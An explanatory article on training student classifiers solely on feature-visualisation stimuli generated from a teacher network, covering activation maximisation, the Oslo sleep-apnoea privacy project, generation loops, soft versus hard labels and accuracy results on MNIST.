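# Training classifiers on feature visualisations instead of real data

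## What it means to train on feature visualisations

A feature visualisation is an artificial input, usually an image, that makes a chosen neuron in a trained neural network respond strongly. Researchers have made such images since 2009 to find out what networks learn. In 2019, computer scientists at the University of Oslo trained a new classifier on these artificial images alone and then tested it on real data. The result depends heavily on the type of classifier being trained.

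### Classifiers and how they learn

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The usual small example is MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, and the classes are the digits 0 to 9. A neural network for this task takes in the 784 pixel values and passes them through several layers of simple units, the neurons. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it from the layer before and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. The last layer has one output neuron per class, so ten for MNIST. The raw value of an output neuron is the score of its class, and a final step, the softmax, turns the scores into class probabilities that add up to 1:

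$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the score of class $c$. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, which is usually called its confidence. A network can be wrong far more than 1% of the time when its confidence is 99%.

The network learns by adjusting its weights, which start out random. During training, a program feeds in labelled examples and uses a loss function to measure how far the output probabilities are from the correct labels. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight. In a process called gradient descent, the program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the cycle many thousands of times. Backpropagation is the algorithm that computes the gradient, working backwards from the output layer.

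### The same procedure, applied to the input

Backpropagation need not stop at the weights. The chain of derivatives runs on to the input, and there it gives, for every pixel, how much a neuron's activation would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Activation maximisation uses this. One freezes the weights of a trained network, starts from an image of random noise, and changes the image until the chosen neuron responds strongly. The aim is to find

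$$x^* = \arg\max_{x} \; a(\theta, x)$$

where $x$ is the input, $\theta$ stands for the fixed weights, and $a$ is the activation of the chosen neuron. A survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, gives the simplest way to get there, a repeated step uphill:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(\theta, x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

with $\epsilon$ a small step size. The loop ends when the activation passes a threshold or after a set number of steps. With a minus sign in place of the plus, the same loop drives the activation down (activation minimisation). The Oslo group's word for an artificial input that comes out of either process is a stimulus. The word comes from neuroscience, where a cell's preferred stimuli are the things that make it fire most. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel found, by showing images to a cat, a cell in its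 visual cortex that fired for bars of light at a particular angle.

When the chosen neuron is an output neuron, one can maximise either the score of the class or its probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the score, because an optimiser can raise the probability of one class just by lowering the scores of the others. But an image that maximises the score for "hartebeest" may raise the score for "impala", a similar antelope, even higher. This makes the image less informative to someone inspecting the neuron. It matters more to someone who wants labelled training examples, because the network may classify an image made for one class as another.

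The formula doesn't require a natural image, and without further constraints the result rarely looks like one. Handwritten digits and photographs make up a tiny fraction of all possible pixel grids. The network was trained only to separate classes, using examples from small parts of this space, but it ends up dividing the whole space into regions. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) discussed this in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. Their leading hypothesis was that a class's region can be far larger than the area its real examples occupy, so a search for high confidence can end deep inside the region and far from any real example. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, pointed to a second cause, in the architecture. Many image networks shrink the image as it passes through the layers, and the shrinking operations leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient,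 which build up in the picture as fine-grained noise. Olah and his colleagues added that nobody fully understood the effect.

### From inspecting neurons to fooling networks

The name and the formula come from Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They fixed the norm, or overall size, of the input, since otherwise the optimiser could raise the activation just by making the numbers larger. They studied hidden neurons, which lie between input and output, in networks trained on unlabelled digits and patches of natural images. For each neuron they started the search from nine different random images, and to their surprise most of the searches arrived at roughly the same pattern. This is convenient for producing one picture per neuron, but it makes it hard to produce thousands of different ones, and the Oslo group later had to work around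 it. Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to the output neurons of a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand categories.

In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues showed that such inputs can look very different from real data. They mostly used evolutionary search, which mutates images at random and keeps those that raise the class probability, but gradient ascent led to the same outcome. Within 50 generations, every run against an MNIST network had produced images that looked like static or abstract patterns, yet the network classified them as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. They then added these images to the training set as an eleventh class, "fooling images", and retrained the network. New fooling images were just as easy to produce, even after fifteen rounds of retraining.

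They also took images evolved against one network and fed them to another. When two ImageNet networks differed only in their random starting weights, the second chose the same class as the first for about 64% of the images. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which differ in design, agreement was 17% in one direction and 21% in the other. With a thousand classes, even 17% is far above chance, so the images contained something both networks had learned, but most of their content did not carry over to the other design. Nobody was training on these images yet, but the result is an early sign of the difficulty the Oslo experiments ran into.

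Much of the later work tried to make the pictures look natural. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) used a generator, a second network that turns a short list of numbers into an image. The generator had already been trained on real photographs to produce realistic pictures. They kept its weights fixed and searched for the list of numbers whose picture activated the target neuron most strongly. Many of the resulting images look almost real. The Oslo group adopted the idea of a generator but did not train theirs on photographs. They start with random weights and adjust them until the classifier responds as wanted.

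In 2017 Olah and colleagues arranged such methods on a scale by how strongly they constrain the image. Optimisation with no constraint, which gives noise, is at one end, and a search through real examples is at the other. Between them are penalties on fine-grained detail, small random shifts and rotations of the image at every step, and learned models of what images look like. The more natural the picture, the harder it is to tell whether a feature in it came from the network under study or from the constraint. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), naive optimisation still gave high-frequency artefacts like those in adversarial examples (inputs altered on purpose to make a network err). *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes another constraint to keep fooling inputs out.

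### Pictures as training data

All of this work assumed that a person would view the visualisations. In *Learning from Higher-Layer Feature Visualizations*, Nikolaidis, Kristiansen and colleagues (2019) used them to train a classifier instead, so they no longer had to mean anything to a person. They generated a large set of stimuli from a network that had already learned from real data, the teacher, and labelled each one with the teacher's own output. They then trained a new classifier, the student, only on these stimuli. In a longer study, *Learning Realistic Patterns from Visually Unrealistic Stimuli*, Nikolaidis, Kristiansen and colleagues (2020) wanted the stimuli to be unrealistic to some extent. They hypothesised that an input built only to excite or inhibit class neurons contains what matters for telling the classes apart, and less of everything else, including whatever might identify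 a patient.

Nikolaidis and colleagues' project, Cesar, aims to let people detect sleep apnoea at home with cheap sensors and a smartphone. In sleep apnoea, breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during the night. The group cites estimates that about a quarter of middle-aged Norwegians are at high risk and that 70 to 80% of cases go undiagnosed. It had access to recordings from A3, a large clinical study at hospitals in Oslo and Trondheim, and used 241,350 minutes of sleep from 438 patients. Privacy rules forbade the group to share these recordings, but it wanted anyone to be able to build their own classifier, for instance one small enough for a weak device, and it could not build one itself for everyone who was interested.

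They rejected three alternatives. Standard ways of anonymising a database do not suit raw sensor signals, because a learning algorithm can recognise a person from the signal itself. Releasing a finished classifier would prevent users from designing their own. Differential privacy, which adds calculated noise to obtain a formal guarantee, often reduces performance too much in their judgement. A set of stimuli seemed to avoid all three problems, because it is a dataset on which anyone can train any model, and none of its records comes from a patient. Separate evidence is needed to show whether the absence of patient records protects the patients.

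### Distillation and the two kinds of label

Researchers were already training networks on the outputs of other networks before 2019. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the practice its usual name, distillation, and its usual form, in which a small student network learns to copy the outputs of a large teacher. The student can learn from hard labels, which give only the class the teacher chooses, or from soft labels, which give the teacher's probability for every class and so carry more information. For example, a picture of a BMW has only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times larger than the one for a carrot. Similarly, the teacher may give one handwritten 2 a small probability of being a 3 and another a small probability of being a 7. To make such small differences count in training, Hinton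 and colleagues divide all scores by a number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax, which evens out the probabilities.

Soft labels can make a small network much more accurate. On MNIST, their big network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained on the ordinary labels made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the big one's soft labels, it made 74. In a further trial, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected one number in that network, its built-in tendency to answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s only from the soft labels on other digits.

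So a student can learn about inputs that are missing from its training set. But Hinton and colleagues' students still trained on real digits, while those in the Oslo experiments did not. Nikolaidis and colleagues argued in 2019 that their method was not distillation because the student trains independently on a synthetic dataset. That distinction has some merit for hard labels, but it is difficult to defend for the soft labels they also used, because the student is then copying the teacher's outputs and only the inputs differ from ordinary distillation. A separate line of research, called data-free distillation, does the same thing, mostly with more constraints on the inputs.

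### Kinds of student, and how to score them

The students in this literature come from five families. A multilayer perceptron is a basic neural network in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so it can detect the same local pattern wherever it occurs. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and computes how much each patch should draw on every other. A support vector machine, which is not a neural network, places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. The 2019 experiments on digits used a convolutional teacher and students from every family except the vision transformer, which appears in the later work on data-free distillation.

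For digits, accuracy (the share of correct answers) is a fair measure. For sleep apnoea it misleads. In the A3 data roughly one minute in five contains an apnoea, so a program that always answered "no apnoea" would be right about 81% of the time and would detect nothing. The longer Oslo study therefore reports kappa for apnoea detection:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement between predictions and true labels, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each answer occurs. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. A program that always answers "no apnoea" also scores 0.

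The natural baseline for a student's score is the real-data reference, which is the score the same architecture gets when it trains on the original data. The gap is the difference between the two scores. The first question is whether a student that has seen only stimuli can classify real data at all, and with how large a gap. The second is whether it has to resemble its teacher to do so. The second question matters at least as much for the Oslo project, because people who build their own classifiers for their own devices will often build something quite unlike the hospital's.

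## Generating a training set from the teacher

A student needs thousands of labelled examples, and in the Oslo experiments all of them come from the teacher. The basic method is activation maximisation on an output neuron. One run gives a single stimulus, or a handful that look nearly the same, and a student would learn very little from one such stimulus per digit. Most of the design work in the two Oslo papers therefore went into generating many different stimuli for each class.

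### The generation loop

In their longer study, Nikolaidis and colleagues describe the procedure as a loop around a generator $G$, which turns a vector $z$ of random numbers into an input of the size the teacher accepts. Where Nguyen and colleagues in 2016 searched for the numbers to feed into a fixed generator, the Oslo group draws new random numbers at every step and changes the generator's weights $\theta_G$. The loop goes as follows:

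1. Choose one of the classes at random, with equal probability for each.
2. Give the generator new random weights.
3. Draw a batch of noise vectors, turn each into an input with the generator, and pass these inputs through the teacher.
4. Compute the loss, which is high when the teacher gives the chosen class a low probability, and adjust the generator's weights by one small step to lower it. The teacher's weights stay fixed.
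5. Draw one or a few fresh noise vectors and turn them into candidate stimuli. Keep a candidate if the teacher's probability for the chosen class exceeds the acceptance threshold, and store the teacher's output as its label.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the run has yielded its quota of stimuli or has reached a fixed limit on the number of steps. Then return to step 1, and stop when the training set is full.

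The loss for a batch of $m$ noise vectors and a chosen class $c$ is

$$L(\theta_G) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log h_T^{(c)}\big(G(\theta_G, z_i)\big)$$

where $h_T^{(c)}$ is the probability the teacher gives to class $c$. This is the cross-entropy between the teacher's output and a target that puts all the probability on $c$. In general, cross-entropy has one term for every class, but here the target is 0 for all the others and their terms vanish. Classifiers usually train with the same loss. Here the program uses it to adjust the generator instead. For a single input $x = G(\theta_G, z)$, the chain rule gives

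$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_G} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta_G}$$

Backpropagation through the teacher gives the first factor, the effect of each pixel on the loss. Continuing through the generator gives the second, which converts the desired changes in pixel brightness into changes to the generator's weights.

In their 2019 paper, Nikolaidis and colleagues described the goal as maximising the raw score of the class, which Simonyan and colleagues had preferred for visualisations. Maximising the class probability is clearly better for training data, because bringing the cross-entropy close to zero ensures that the teacher assigns the image to the intended class.

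The same two steps can be seen in numbers. Suppose a teacher has three classes, A, B and C, the loop has chosen B, and the acceptance threshold is 0.96. A run might go like this:

| Stage of the run | A | B | C | Loss | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.61 | rejected |
| After some steps | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.51 | rejected |
| Later | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.11 | rejected |
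| End | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.03 | accepted |

The loss in each row is the negative natural logarithm of the probability for B. At the start, its derivatives with respect to the three scores are 0.50, −0.80 and 0.30 (each class's probability, with 1 subtracted for the target class). A gradient descent step raises B's score and lowers the other two, A's more than C's because A has the higher probability. From the second row on, the teacher classifies the image as B, but the program discards each candidate until B's probability exceeds 0.96. The accepted image gets the hard label B or the soft label (0.02, 0.97, 0.01). Students trained on soft labels perform better, at least when the student has the teacher's architecture.

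By the last row, the derivative for B has shrunk from −0.80 to −0.03, so plain gradient descent would be very slow near the end. The group used Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients, which offsets part of the slowdown.

### Alternatives to the generator

A simpler alternative is to use the teacher to label random noise. In a preliminary experiment on MNIST by Nikolaidis and colleagues, a student trained on 1,000 noise images labelled this way reached about 20% accuracy on real digits, while one trained on 1,000 stimuli reached 92.9%. They suggest that stimuli work better because they come from parts of the input space where the teacher is confident, and that these parts hold the features that distinguish the classes. This explanation assumes that the teacher's labels are reliable well beyond its training data, which the fooling images of 2014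 give reason to doubt. It also assumes that the stimuli reach all the important confident regions of a class, not just one.

The group also considered code inversion, which reconstructs an input from the activations it caused in one of the network's layers. Unlike activation maximisation, which needs only the teacher, code inversion needs the original data or at least the activations it produced. The point of the project was to avoid using either at this stage.

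Their loss also omits the usual constraints that make visualisations look natural, because they did not want to restrict the search. Data-free distillation often does restrict it, for instance by keeping the averages inside the teacher close to those stored from real data. The Oslo generator for digits, however, ends in three deconvolutional layers, which build a larger image from a smaller one. Each number in the smaller image affects a patch of neighbouring pixels, so the generator still produces some patterns more easily than others.

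### Why the stimuli come out alike

A neuron can respond to very different inputs. Nguyen and colleagues give the well-known example of a human brain cell that fires for the actress Halle Berry whether the patient sees her face, sees her in costume or reads her name. An output neuron for the digit 7 may similarly respond to a 7 with or without a crossbar. The Oslo method depends on this variety, since a class with only one kind of preferred input would yield only one kind of stimulus. But gradient ascent may not find this variety. It goes uphill from wherever it starts, and Erhan and colleagues found that even different starts often lead to the same pattern.

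A generator makes this worse, because its starting points are closer together than random images would be. In 2019 Nikolaidis and colleagues gave their generator new random weights 1,000 times, and the teacher assigned its output to the same class every time, before any maximisation. Initial weights are usually small, so the number that reaches each output pixel is close to zero. The generator's last operation is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1 and turns zero into 0.5, so every new generator starts by producing nearly the same mid-grey image. All the runs for a class therefore start close together, and since a run ends as soon as the threshold is passed, they tend to end close together too.

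The group found that larger initial weights, the seemingly obvious fix, interfere with the maximisation. They suspected that the pixels end up too close to 0 or 1. The slope of a sigmoid with output $s$ is $s(1-s)$, which is 0.25 for a mid-grey pixel and about 0.01 for a pixel at 0.99, so a nearly white pixel hardly responds to the gradient. In a run that fails this way, the image is almost entirely black and white from the start, and the loss barely falls. Noise vectors with larger values cause the same problem.

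The remedy in the 2019 paper was to move the generator to a different starting point before each maximisation. The program picks a random subset of the classes and spends a random number of steps either raising or lowering the teacher's activation for them. It then maximises the activation for the target class. To make a stimulus for 3, it might first drive the generator towards 7, or away from 0, 4 and 8. The run then approaches the region of confident 3s from a different direction and may enter it at a different place. The group called this attraction and repulsion.

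Nikolaidis and colleagues show three batches of digit stimuli made this way, one after attraction to a single class, one after attraction to many and one after repulsion from many. The batches also differ in learning rate and batch size, so the pictures don't show how much the preliminary movement contributed. The preliminary movement is a sensible answer to a problem they had measured, but they didn't compare students trained with and without it, so the size of its effect is unknown.

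They kept restarting and adding stimuli until the student stopped improving on the test digits. Strictly, test data should play no part in such decisions, because stopping when the test score peaks slightly inflates that score. The effect is probably small compared with the differences between kinds of student, which are tens of percentage points.

### Later ways of adding variety

The loop in the longer study has no preliminary phase. Instead, Nikolaidis and colleagues used several simpler measures, though not all of them in every experiment.

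Restarts remained the most basic of these. The printed loop gives the generator new weights for every run. In an appendix, however, the same generator moves on to another class after a success and restarts only sporadically, mainly because it becomes numerically unstable if it runs for too long. The experiments may have used both forms at different times. Numerical instability is easy to notice because the loss jumps around or stops being a valid number.

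The group also took very few stimuli from each run. A generator that has passed the threshold could produce any number of further stimuli with almost no extra computation, but they would closely resemble each other, especially those from the same optimisation step. The group therefore kept one to five candidates at a time, and usually just one in the main experiments. It did not settle whether penalising similarity could make a single generator more productive.

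The acceptance threshold can vary as well. Because a run stops soon after it passes the threshold, a fixed value of 0.99 produces stimuli that the teacher classifies with nearly equal confidence. With a new random threshold for each run, some stimuli lie deep inside a class's region and others nearer its edge. Nikolaidis and colleagues tried this in 2019, drawing thresholds between 0.90 and 0.99. With 60,000 stimuli, the student's accuracy was 95.74%, against 95.51% with the threshold fixed at 0.99. Results varied by about that much between repeated runs, so there is little evidence that random thresholds helped the student.

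Larger initial weights returned in the longer study in spite of the earlier trouble, with a warning that they can make the maximisation unstable. A more thorough change was to replace the generator with an editor. The program draws an image $x_r$ in which every pixel is random, and a network $E$ with weights $\theta_E$ produces changes to it:

$$x = \mathrm{resc}\big(x_r + E(\theta_E, z)\big)$$

The function resc rescales the sum to fit the permitted range of pixel values. Training then adjusts $\theta_E$ exactly as it would adjust the weights of a generator. In the first version of the study, Nikolaidis and colleagues reported that on MNIST the editor gave better results than a generator with the same architecture and number of stimuli, but they gave no figures for the comparison.

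The editor can start from any image, whereas a fresh generator always begins near grey. This advantage is limited in practice because the starting images all look like static, even though they differ in every pixel. When 784 pixels are independent and uniformly random, their average brightness almost always falls within 0.03 of one half, and hardly any image contains a large dark area or a long stroke.

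### Measuring the spread

To check whether these measures worked, Nikolaidis and colleagues calculated the Euclidean distance between stimuli of the same class, which is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. For each class they reported the median of the maximum distances between its members, so the figures describe how far a class extends rather than how far apart two typical members are. They tested the full procedure and two reduced versions. One fixed the threshold at 0.98 instead of drawing it from between 0.96 and 0.99. The other generated ten candidates at a time instead of one, so it needed fewer restarts to fill the set.

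| Images | Average over the ten digits | Lowest and highest digit |
|---|---|---|
| Stimuli, full procedure | 18.03 | 16.32 to 19.62 |
| Stimuli, fixed threshold | 16.60 | 15.08 to 18.19 |
| Stimuli, fewer restarts | 15.19 | 11.98 to 20.28 |
| Real digits | 11.79 | 9.57 to 12.80 |

Fewer restarts reduced the average spread by about 16%, and a fixed threshold reduced it by 8%. Fewer restarts also made the spread uneven across classes. The spread of the stimuli for 6 fell from 17.85 to 13.07, close to the 12.11 of real 6s, while the spread for 3 rose from 18.52 to 20.28. The only other increase was for 2, where the fixed threshold gave a slightly larger spread than the full procedure. Restarting often therefore seems more valuable than varying the threshold, as one would expect if each run explores only one small area.

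It is less clear whether the spread helps students learn. The group hypothesised that a wider spread might make up for the stimuli's lack of realism, but they compared only distances, not the accuracy of students trained on the reduced sets. Images can also be far apart without varying in a useful way. Two images of uniformly random grey pixels typically lie about 11.4 apart, which is close to the figure for real digits, yet a student trained on such noise learned almost nothing. Two images of random black and white pixels lie about 19.8 apart, farther than the stimuli. Part of the stimuli's spread may therefore come from high contrast all over the image, whereas real digits share a large black background. The measure is good at detecting a generator that keeps producing the same thing, but it can't show that the stimuli differ in ways that help a student.

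A stronger test is to check whether adding stimuli still improves the student. If accuracy on real data levels off early, well below the teacher's, the new stimuli are probably repeating the old ones. The student's accuracy on the stimuli can't replace this test, because in 2019 every kind of student learned to classify the stimuli during training, including those that then failed on real digits. The test requires real data, so in the Oslo setting the hospital or research group that owns the teacher has to run it.

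### Setting the acceptance threshold

To set the threshold for a class, Nikolaidis and colleagues passed its real examples through the teacher and took the median activation of the class neuron. A stimulus therefore has to excite that neuron at least as strongly as about half of the real examples do. In the first version of the study, they justified demanding this much confidence by arguing that where a good teacher is undecided, the true class is probably unclear too, so a student has little to learn.

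The listed values are minimum thresholds, and each run draws its own threshold between the minimum and 1. The minimum was 0.9 for digits and 0.95 for Apnea-ECG, a public collection of sleep recordings with a label for every minute. It was 0.7 for the A3 recordings, where even classifiers trained on real data make more mistakes, and 0.6 gave similar results. It was 0.5 in an experiment on classifying sleep stages, which has five classes. Since no minimum is below 0.5, the teacher's top answer for a stimulus that passes is always the chosen class, so the stimulus gets the intended hard label.

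If the threshold is too high, few candidates pass and many runs reach the step limit with nothing to keep. The group noticed slow generation and, in some cases, a weaker student. It then lowered the threshold for the class concerned, for example to the lowest activation among that class's real examples. Counting the stimuli per class would also reveal the problem. The program picks the class before the run starts, and a failed run adds nothing to the set, so a class with too strict a threshold ends up with fewer stimuli than the rest.

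When the target's probability is near 1, raising it slightly requires a large increase in the target's lead over the other classes. Measured in scores, its lead over all of them together is $\log(p/(1-p))$, which is about 2.2 at a probability of 0.90, 4.6 at 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 therefore more than doubles the lead that a stimulus must reach.

The extra effort doesn't make the images more realistic. Even with a generator trained on photographs, Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly a neuron responded and how recognisable the picture was. The Oslo generator has no such training, so its images are even less likely to become recognisable as the threshold rises.

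### Keeping medical signals in range

Erhan and colleagues limited the size of their inputs with a fixed norm, and the Oslo generator limits it with the range of its output. For digits, the sigmoid sets this range, since pixel values run from 0 to 1. Signals from the body can be positive or negative and usually have no natural maximum. For most of the medical data, Nikolaidis and colleagues ended the generator with tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and multiplied the result by a constant derived from the largest and smallest values in the training data.

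This choice is workable, but the two most extreme measurements in the whole dataset determine the range of every stimulus. In recordings made outside a laboratory, an extreme value may come from a badly placed sensor, and the A3 data contain many minutes in which a sensor was out of place or gave a poor signal. If such an artefact sets the constant, the generator can produce signals far stronger than any normal breathing. If the constant is too small, the peaks of the stimuli will be cut off at the limit. A plot of real and artificial values side by side should show much larger swings in the stimuli in the first case and a pile-up of values at both ends of the range in the second.

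### How long to train the teacher

With a small set of stimuli, the most accurate teacher doesn't produce the best student. Nikolaidis and colleagues trained teachers on MNIST for different lengths of time, generated 1,000 stimuli from each, and trained a student of the same architecture on each set. The best students came from teachers trained for only about 390 to 790 batches of 128 digits, or roughly one to two passes through the training data. With longer training, the teachers kept improving, but their students' accuracy dropped significantly.

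The study reports this without a firm explanation. A teacher may become more confident the longer it trains, even in regions where it has no data. A generator could then pass the threshold after only small changes to its starting image, so the stimulus would contain less of what distinguishes the class. With a briefly trained teacher, the image would have to change more. If so, the choice of threshold and the length of training should depend on each other, and a stricter threshold might recover some of the loss. The group did not report testing this.

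Stopping the teacher's training early limits how good the student can become, because the student is copying a weaker teacher. For its MNIST experiments, the group compromised on 3,125 batches, or seven to eight passes through the data. By then the teacher was good, and students trained on 1,000 stimuli were not yet at their worst. The group used similar criteria for the apnoea teachers. The experiment covers only sets of 1,000 stimuli. With much larger sets, training the teacher for longer may well be better, since more stimuli can make up for each one being less useful to the student, but not for the teacher's mistakes. An overtrained teacher has an excellent score but produces a weak student, so overtraining can't be detected from the teacher's validation score alone.

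### The cost of generation

Nikolaidis and colleagues generated 3,000 digit stimuli in about 360 seconds on a single graphics card. They compared this with two standard ways of making artificial data. A variational autoencoder learns to compress real examples into a few numbers and rebuild them, and can then make new examples from random numbers. It took 1,076 seconds to train. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains a generator against a second network that tries to tell the generator's output from real data. It took 2,628 seconds. Both methods learn directly from real examples and aim to produce realistic ones, whereas Nikolaidis and colleagues' generator needs only the teacher, which has to be trained first.

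Stimuli are faster to generate in this comparison mainly because the set is small. Nearly every stimulus needs its own run, so the total time grows in proportion to their number, at 0.12 seconds each. A trained autoencoder or GAN can produce further examples in almost no time. At these rates, the autoencoder becomes the faster method overall beyond about 9,000 examples and the GAN beyond about 22,000. A set of 60,000 stimuli, as large as MNIST's own training set, would take two hours. In 2019, Nikolaidis and colleagues had already named synthesis time and the number of images a student needs as the things to improve next. Two hours on one graphics card is still modest for a hospital that generates a set once and then gives it to everyone.

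## How well a student with the teacher's architecture does

A student with the same architecture as its teacher would reproduce the teacher exactly if it had the same weights, so any shortfall must come from the stimuli, the labels or the training, not from the student's design. In their longer study, Nikolaidis and colleagues note that such a student could in theory imitate its teacher perfectly. They add that this is of little practical use when the inputs have many dimensions and differ from the real ones, unless those inputs come from a well-chosen part of the input space.

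### Noise as a control

The group's preliminary experiment with noise images supports this. A student trained on 1,000 teacher-labelled images classified about 20% of real digits correctly when the images were noise, twice what guessing would give, and 92.91% when they were stimuli.

Noise and stimuli may differ in class balance as well as in the teacher's confidence. The generation loop picks every class equally often, so a set of stimuli is roughly balanced. A teacher won't necessarily spread noise images evenly over the digits, and in 2019 one put the output of 1,000 fresh generators into a single class. If something similar happened with the noise, the student was trained on hardly any examples of most digits. A student that can recognise only two of the ten digits scores about 20%, so class balance may explain part of the difference. A control with equal numbers of noise images per digit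 would show whether it does, provided that the teacher classifies some noise as a 4 or a 9.

### How accuracy grows with the number of stimuli

In 2019, Nikolaidis and colleagues trained students on growing sets of stimuli with hard labels and, for comparison, on equally large samples of real digits. They also tried soft labels at several set sizes. The table gives the students' percentage accuracy on real test digits.

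| Training images | Stimuli, hard labels | Stimuli, soft labels | Real digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 63.0 | 82.0 | 92.5 |
| 2,000 | 85.5 | | 96.8 |
| 4,000 | 87.5 | 94.9 | 98.3 |
| 12,000 | 92.7 | | 98.8 |
| 20,000 | 94.0 | | 99.1 |
| 40,000 | 94.8 | | 99.3 |
| 60,000 | 95.5 | 97.9 | 99.3 |
| 80,000 | 95.7 | | |
| 120,000 | 96.5 | 98.1 | |
| 180,000 | 96.7 | | |

The student needed 12,000 stimuli with hard labels to match the accuracy it reached with 400 real digits. Soft labels make up much of the difference, since 4,000 stimuli with soft labels did as well as 40,000 with hard ones. A student trained on 45,000 stimuli with soft labels reached 97.18% accuracy, higher than one trained on 180,000 with hard labels.

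The two columns of stimuli are not quite comparable, because the hard-label sets up to 80,000 used a fixed acceptance threshold of 0.99, while the two largest hard-label sets and all the soft-label sets used random thresholds between 0.90 and 0.99. At 60,000 stimuli, the group tried both label types with random thresholds. Hard labels gave 95.74% accuracy and soft labels 97.90%, which is about half the error rate. Random thresholds alone had changed accuracy by only about 0.2 points, so most of soft labels' much larger advantage at 400 stimuli probably also comes from the labels.

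Nikolaidis and colleagues argue that a student could eventually match its teacher, because the supply of stimuli is unlimited and the student has the capacity, but the trend suggests this would take a very large set. Beyond 20,000 stimuli with hard labels, each doubling of the set removed roughly a sixth of the remaining errors. At that rate, a student would need around 50 million stimuli to get from the 3.5% error at 120,000 to the teacher's 0.7%, and going from 120,000 to 180,000 helped even less than the trend predicts. With soft labels, doubling the set from 60,000 to 120,000 removed only about a ninth of the errors, though the error rate was already much lower. Better labels and more varied stimuli therefore look more promising than larger sets. The researchers had also hoped that a student might learn better from stimuli than from real data, but reported that this goal could not be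 met.

The longer study reports 92.91% accuracy with 1,000 stimuli in its noise control, but elsewhere it gives a slightly lower figure, 92%, for 3,000 stimuli. The figures most likely come from different settings or from teachers trained for different lengths of time, and the 92% may just be a rounded example of what a small set can do. Both are plausible for soft labels, given 82.0% at 400 stimuli and 94.9% at 4,000, but they should not be read as two points on one curve.

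### Stimuli pushed away from real digits

One of the 2019 experiments made the stimuli less like real digits on purpose. The generator still had to produce an image that the teacher classified confidently, say as a 3. In separate steps, the program also adjusted the generator to increase the distance between this image and real 3s in the teacher's second-to-last layer. The distance is the Euclidean one between two lists of activations:

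$$L_2 = -\sum_{n} \big\lVert a_{L-1}(x_n) - a_{L-1}(G(z)) \big\rVert$$

Here $x_n$ are real examples of the class, $G(z)$ is the generated image and $a_{L-1}$ is the activations in the second-to-last layer. These steps used a learning rate three to five times smaller than the maximisation steps, so that they would not undo the maximisation.

With 60,000 such stimuli and hard labels, a student with the teacher's architecture reached 94.33%, against 95.51% with ordinary stimuli. The loss is small, given that the constraint works directly against resemblance to the real data. Very different activations in that layer can give the output neuron the same high score, and a student can apparently learn a good deal from combinations that real digits never produce. However, it is unclear how far the extra steps moved the stimuli, since the small learning rate may have kept the effect modest. This variant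 also needs real digits during generation, which the ordinary method does not.

### Why soft labels help

A soft label carries more information than a hard one because the ratio of two softmax probabilities gives the difference between the two scores:

$$\log \frac{p_a}{p_b} = z_a - z_b$$

Ten probabilities therefore determine nine score differences. In the earlier example with three classes, the accepted stimulus had the soft label (0.02, 0.97, 0.01), so the teacher's score for B is 3.9 above its score for A and 4.6 above its score for C. The hard label B gives only the highest-scoring class, not the size of its lead or the order of A and C.

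The labels also change where training stops. For each class, the derivative of the student's loss with respect to that class's score is the student's probability minus the label's probability. With the hard label, the derivative for B reaches zero only when the student's probability is exactly 1, which a softmax never produces, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. With the soft label, the derivative reaches zero at 0.97. The student therefore learns the teacher's confidence as well as its top class. This is useful for stimuli because an image at 0.90 is closer to the teacher's decision boundary than one at 0.99, and hard labels give both images the same target.

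A competing explanation is that any softening of the labels would help by discouraging overconfidence. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. They compared students trained on the true labels, on a teacher's soft labels, or on smoothed labels, which take a little probability from the true class and divide it evenly among the others. With a tenth of the training images, students trained on the true labels reached 35.4% accuracy. Smoothing added 0.4 points and the teacher's soft labels added 25.5. With all the images, smoothing added 0.5 points and the teacher's soft labels added 2.1. The benefit therefore comes mostly from the teacher's particular probabilities, and it is largest when data are scarce. When they replaced the soft labels with the teacher's hard labels, the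 gains shrank, most of all for small training sets.

Their students trained on real photographs, so the result applies to stimuli only by analogy. But the Oslo figures follow the same pattern, with the advantage of soft labels falling from 19 points at 400 stimuli to 7 at 4,000 and about 2 at 60,000.

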